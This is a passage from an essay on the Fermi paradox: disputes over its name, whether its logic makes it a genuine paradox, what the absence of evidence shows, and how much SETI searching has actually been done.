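Others had disliked the label long before Gray. Shklovsky reportedly urged people to call it the "Hart Paradox", although his own book with Sagan had helped to make Fermi's question famous. Charles Seeger's *Fermi Question, Fermi Paradox: One Hit, One Out* (1985) kept Fermi's question but rejected "Fermi paradox" as "an unfortunate and thoroughly misleading appellation". In 1990 the astrophysicist Paul Wesson used "Fermi-Hart paradox". Webb suggested "Tsiolkovsky–Fermi–Viewing–Hart paradox", which omits Tipler, but uses the short name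 in the rest of his book.

Gray's "Hart-Tipler argument" differs from most of these because it names something else. Webb uses "Fermi paradox" for the open puzzle, to which our being alone is only one possible answer. Gray admitted "a slight difference" between the two, but the difference is large for anyone who uses "Fermi paradox" as Webb does. A writer who thinks that aliens exist but stay at home can work on the Fermi paradox, but could hardly call this work on the Hart-Tipler argument, except as an attempt to refute it.

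### Does a wrong name do any harm?

The renaming was received well at first. Centauri Dreams called Gray's "an interesting point", and Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, also from 2015, adopted the name "Hart-Tipler conjecture" and said that Fermi had never made the argument. It also stated as fact that Fermi supposed interstellar travel to be infeasible or that travellers had never found the Earth. The letters of 1984 are not strong enough evidence to state either as fact.

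In his 2016 reply, Ćirković listed many wrong names besides planetary nebulae that do astronomy no harm. "Nova" is Latin for "new", but a supernova is an old star. Astronomers count carbon and oxygen as metals, and the Hubble constant varies over time in most models of the universe. His closest parallel is Olbers' paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark if stars fill an endless universe. It is named after the German astronomer Heinrich Olbers, but Ćirković pointed out that Digges, Kepler, Halley and Chéseaux all had better claims to it.

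These examples weaken the complaint that Hart and Tipler lose credit, because scientists often name things after the wrong person and the work goes on. But even Olbers' paradox is a poor parallel for the authority that Fermi's name lends. Olbers published an analysis of the dark sky in 1826, whereas Fermi published nothing on aliens, and nobody knows whether he reasoned as Hart did. Astronomers also now know why the sky is dark, so they no longer need anyone's authority on the question.

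Ćirković later provided a good example of what worried Gray. In his reply, he wrote that nobody knows for certain exactly what Fermi said at lunch. Two years later, in an essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Our Attitude Toward Aliens Proves We Still Think We’re Special* (2018), he told readers how Fermi had reasoned. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a species travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. According to the essay, this "constituted a paradox" for Fermi.

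None of the letters contains this calculation. Even York, who remembered Fermi making estimates, mentioned neither the width of the Galaxy nor the speed of a ship. The method is essentially Hart's, with ships a tenth as fast. Ćirković had already linked Fermi to it in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), which gives the time needed to colonise the Galaxy as 1 million to 100 million years and calls it the "Fermi-Hart timescale". Gray was therefore right that the name leads people, including specialists, to credit Fermi with Hart's reasoning. But Ćirković was using Fermi's reputation to argue that scientists should take the problem more seriously, so this misattribution does not show that the name discourages research.

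In the same essay, Ćirković complained that much of the scientific community ignores or mocks the paradox. He said that the journal *Astrobiology*, which had published Gray's paper, had recently adopted a policy of not considering manuscripts on the subject, including short communications and book reviews. He gave no date for the policy and quoted no statement from the journal. If he is right, the editors went much further than Gray, who wanted to change the paradox's name but did not ask anyone to stop writing about the problem.

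The name "Fermi paradox" was still in use in 2026, even among Gray's admirers. *A Brief-Ish History of SETI. Part VIII* says that he summarised the arguments against the paradox "brilliantly", but still calls it "the Paradox". Wikipedia's main article is titled "Fermi paradox" and reports Gray's criticism. A separate, much shorter article is titled "Hart–Tipler conjecture", the name Gray proposed to correct the misattribution to Fermi. Wikipedia treats the conjecture as one proposed solution to the paradox, which is roughly how Stephenson described Hart's view in 1977. The shorter article also wrongly credits Hart with calculating that a wave of self-replicating probes could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Hart's figure was for colonists in ships, and it was Tipler's argument that used self-replicating machines.

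## Is there a paradox?

Gray could be right about the whole history and the puzzle could still be real. The reasoning behind it comes down to five statements:

1. Many other technological civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy.
2. Some of them can travel between the stars, and do.
3. They have had enough time to fill the Galaxy.
4. In filling it they would have reached Earth, and they would still be here.
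5. None of them is here.

These cannot all be true, because the first four imply that somebody is here. We can't tell by logic alone which one to drop. Hart dropped the first, after defending the third with his estimate of how fast colonists could spread. Someone who thinks star travel is impossible can drop the second instead, and someone who thinks UFOs are alien craft can drop the fifth.

Gray objected that the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, not a paradox, and that it rests on speculation. He listed four tacit assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the hundred billion or more colonised worlds, and that the Galaxy would stay colonised for millions or billions of years. He wrote that any of them might be false, so the argument "can not be valid".

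The assumption that colonists would stay everywhere they went is probably the weakest. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, compared it with our own behaviour. For decades, aircraft have let people cross the Earth in days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious sign of humans.

But doubts of this kind do not make an argument invalid. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid but unsound. Hart's argument is also valid if Gray's four assumptions are included as premises, but whether it is sound remains open. Gray may have meant "valid" in the everyday sense of "good". Even so, he showed only that nobody knows that the premises are true, which leaves Hart's conclusion unproved rather than refuted.

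### What counts as a paradox

Gray defines a paradox as a self-contradictory statement or "a seemingly logical argument that leads to a contradiction". The five statements seem to fit the second part of this definition. Gray ruled them out partly because he thought that a *reductio*, "like a paradox", depends on every statement being true. But the statements in a paradox cannot all be true, since they contradict one another, and they only have to look true.

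Philosophers have usually defined "paradox" more loosely than Gray did. W. V. Quine used the word for any conclusion that sounds absurd at first but has an argument to support it. One of his examples was a village barber who shaves all the men in the village who do not shave themselves, and no others. Such a barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't, so Quine concluded that there is no such barber. He called this reasoning a *reductio ad absurdum* and still counted it as a paradox, so Gray was wrong to treat the two as alternatives.

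Mark Sainsbury's more demanding definition requires a seemingly unacceptable conclusion, reached by seemingly acceptable reasoning from seemingly acceptable premises. Here the unacceptable conclusion is that aliens are on Earth, and nobody seriously disputes the reasoning. Whether this is a paradox therefore depends on how acceptable the first four statements seem, and people disagree about that. Gray found the ones about travel and colonisation too speculative.

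Seeger reached much the same view in *Fermi Question, Fermi Paradox* in 1985, using a different argument. He thought that a paradox arises when someone notices a contradiction between a principle and an accepted belief. His principles were that physics works the same way elsewhere, that it produced us naturally, and that our microwave transmissions reveal our presence. He concluded from these that others may exist and may be recognisable from a great distance. These possibilities don't contradict our having found nobody. There would be a paradox only if we believed that others very probably exist and would very probably have shown up.

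### Two earlier attempts at the logic

Robert Freitas, who wanted scientists to search the Solar System for alien artefacts, had already based his objection on that "probably". *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (Freitas 1985) sets out the argument like this: if aliens exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we have probably observed them; we have not; therefore they are not here and do not exist. This version is invalid. If the buses are running, one will probably come within ten minutes, but waiting ten minutes without seeing one does not prove that there are no buses.

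Freitas also considered a second version, in which "probably here" and "probably observed" are treated as statements in their own right. He called that invalid too, because nobody can establish its last premise. Costa-Leite (2022), in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses*, replied that the second version is valid. It twice applies the rule that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false. Whether the premises are true is a question of soundness, which Freitas confused with validity thirty years before Gray did.

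Costa-Leite's own formalisation has three inconsistent statements: if alien intelligences exist, they are detectable; they exist; and they are not detectable. Costa-Leite concludes from this that the paradox is real. On this view, Gray attacked a straw man, because Costa-Leite, like Webb, treats our being alone as only one solution to the paradox.

That is a fair criticism of Gray's choice of target, but inconsistency is too easy a test for a paradox. "If there were a tiger in the garden I would see it; there is a tiger; I do not see one" is just as inconsistent, but it would not trouble anyone, because there was no reason to believe in the tiger. Whether there is a paradox depends on the reasons for believing in aliens, and Costa-Leite admits that the formalisation leaves out their probability. Costa-Leite's third statement also goes further than the evidence, because our failure to detect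 aliens does not show that they are undetectable.

### What absence can show

Seeger wrote that "as a matter of simple logic, absent evidence can prove nothing." He accepted that we have not noticed aliens, but not that they are absent, since for all anyone knew there were monoliths buried a few metres underground. Freitas estimated in 1985 that at least 99.999 percent of the space around the Sun was unexplored for objects between 1 and 10 metres across, as was 99.96 percent of the Solar System's solid surface.

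This matters a good deal for small probes like those Tipler imagined, but much less for Hart's colonists. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if anyone had ever taken over the Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact.

Seeger was right that absence proves nothing, but it can still be evidence. Freitas denied that probability theory could help, because there are no statistics on aliens and any figure would be a guess. But guesses are enough to show how the argument works, and the numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

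Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that 100 other civilisations arose in the Galaxy and a 50 percent chance that none did. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that interstellar travel is feasible for anyone. If it is, each civilisation has an independent 5 percent chance of being here now, so the chance that none of the 100 is here is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Finding nobody here changes the probabilities as follows.

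| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100 civilisations, travel feasible | 25% | 0.2% |
| 100 civilisations, travel not feasible | 25% | 33.3% |
| No civilisations, travel feasible | 25% | 33.3% |
| No civilisations, travel not feasible | 25% | 33.3% |

The chance that the other civilisations exist has fallen from 50 percent to about 33 percent, which is a real change but far from proof that we are alone. The chance that travel is not feasible has risen from 50 percent to about 67 percent, so the same observation supports both Hart's conclusion and the opinion Gray attributed to Fermi.

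Now suppose that travel is certainly feasible. The chance that the 100 civilisations exist then falls from 50 percent to about 0.6 percent. If there were only one possible civilisation, the chance that it exists would fall only to about 49 percent. This is why Hart kept insisting that an explanation must cover every civilisation. An explanation that gives each civilisation a 95 percent chance of being missing accounts well for the absence of one, but very poorly for the absence of all 100.

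A barrier common to all civilisations is different, because a single fact would stop every one of them. As long as there is a 50 percent chance that nobody can travel, even a million civilisations would not reduce the figure in the example to less than a third. Hart's reasoning is therefore strong against the suggestion that aliens all happened to stay at home, but weaker against the suggestion that star travel is impossible, because there he had to rely on his calculations about fuel. Of the reasons York remembered Fermi giving, the impossibility of star travel is the clearest example of a common barrier.

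### The Great Silence

Ćirković thought this discussion of travel was too narrow. He thought the name "Fermi's paradox" should refer to the more general problem that the writer and scientist David Brin had called the Great Silence in 1983. We see no activities or traces of other civilisations anywhere in our past light cone, which is everything whose light has had time to reach us. Ćirković held that this is incompatible with there being many such civilisations, given the usual assumptions about what they could do. Besides visits, the traces could include a radio beacon or a vast engineering project around another star, neither of which would require its builders to leave home.

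He also rejected the idea that a paradox must be a logical contradiction. Physicists speak of Olbers' paradox and of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules. In such cases, well-supported expectations conflict with each other or with observation, and physicists have learned from working out why.

Ćirković argued that the clash had become worse, mainly because the astronomer Charles Lineweaver calculated in 2001 that the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy is 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years, almost 2 billion more than the Earth's. If life elsewhere develops at about the pace it did here, other civilisations should on average be older than ours by a similar amount. Crawford, who cites Gray's objections to the name but keeps it because it has stuck, uses an average age of 7 billion years and gets a head start of 2.5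 billion years.

This is a good reason to expect any other civilisations to be old, but not to expect many of them, since we can't infer how often life begins from the age of a planet. The Great Silence also has a drawback that Ćirković did not mention. It avoids Hart's bold assumptions about travel, but it requires assuming that we would have noticed the traces by now, whereas Hart could be fairly sure that nobody had colonised the Earth.

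### How much has anyone searched?

Gray had already challenged that assumption in 2015, when he reported that surveys of much of the sky had covered only 0.3 GHz of the radio spectrum, and targeted searches of 800 stars only 2 GHz. The easiest range to use from the ground is 1 to 10 GHz, and in space the range extends to 60 GHz. Most searches also looked at each position for only a few minutes, so they would probably have missed a transmitter that was usually off. Gray concluded that an incomplete search cannot be evidence that aliens are completely absent.

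Wright and colleagues tried to measure how incomplete the search for signals was. They imagined a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions, including a signal's position, frequency, strength and how often it repeats, and calculated that the main radio searches had covered $6.0 \times 10^{-18}$ of it. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, this would be about 8,000 litres, or a small swimming pool. They also calculated that one large search, of 692 stars, could not rule out a network of one-megawatt beacons about a light year apart, broadcasting constantly in every direction.

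This is still the usual estimate. In Astronomy's *Should we keep looking for ET?* (2026), Sofia Sheikh of the SETI Institute used the swimming pool comparison to argue that "There is no Great Silence". Even the new survey described in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) should take about four years to cover a thin strip of sky. It uses the Allen Telescope Array to follow the narrow band from which observers could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun, and as now designed it will cover only about a tenth of the band's width.

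The swimming pool comparison makes the searches sound more useless than they are. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the calculation ignores how likely a signal is in each part of the haystack, so much of the unsearched volume may not be worth searching. Gray's count of 800 stars also includes only those that astronomers deliberately aimed at, but a radio telescope picks up whatever else lies in its field of view. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) estimates that 1,229 pointings by the Breakthrough Listen project took in about 6.2 million stellar objects.

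Searches that find nothing can also limit how common transmitters could be. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, concludes with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that the search could have detected. Such a transmitter would have to appear about 5,000 times as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo and send within a narrow range of frequencies. If the same limit held for all the Galaxy's hundred billion stars, there could still be about six million such transmitters. Radio silence is therefore some evidence, but Gray was right that it is weak.

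### Replacing surprise with uncertainty

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) accepted the usual framing, including the story that Fermi himself was puzzled, and asked whether anyone had good reason to expect other civilizations to exist. They criticized the habit of putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, as though the factors were known exactly.

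They illustrated the problem with a toy example. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors are sometimes low at once, which the calculation with middle values leaves out.

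For the real calculation, they gave each factor a range based on current knowledge. The range for the origin of life was by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before taking into account that we have seen no other civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 percent for the Galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe, so finding none should not surprise us much.

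When Sandberg and colleagues added the evidence of absence, finding nothing around 1,000 stars raised the 52 percent only to 53, whereas the absence of any interstellar settlement in our neighbourhood raised it to 99.6. These figures fit the view that radio silence is weak evidence, while the absence of colonists is strong evidence if one grants the assumptions about travel. They also allowed for a systematic failure, in which every search misses for the same reason. This possibility limits the effect of absence much as the common barrier does in the example above.

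Sandberg and colleagues agree with Gray that there is no paradox, but for nearly the opposite reason. Gray saw no reason to doubt that aliens exist but doubted that they would travel and fill the Galaxy, whereas Sandberg and colleagues doubted that we know enough to expect aliens to exist. It is unclear how much weight their exact percentages deserve, since these depend heavily on the enormous range they used for the origin of life. When they used the spread of published estimates instead, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 30 percent, which is still far too high for silence to be astonishing.

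In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) objected that this calculation ignores our own civilisation. They ruled out any estimate that gave less than a 5 percent chance of even one civilisation in the observable universe. In their version of the calculation, this cut the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 percent to 2.4 percent. The step is controversial because anyone who asks the question must live where life arose, however rare it is. Many researchers infer that our existence is little evidence of how common life is. Even if Baak and Snoek are right, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls only from 48 percent to 32 percent, so a lack of neighbours would still not be very surprising.

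Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimated the probability that a signal would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have received one. The median probability was below 42 percent across a wide range of assumptions. The median was below 6 percent if habitable planets generally need about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological civilisation, as the Earth did. Ćirković and Crawford start from a similar assumption and expect the Galaxy to be full of ancient civilisations, whereas Spahn and Teufl count only those close enough to detect whose signals would arrive in that short period. Nobody in their model settles other planets, so it can explain why we have detected no radio signals, but not why Hart's colonists never came.
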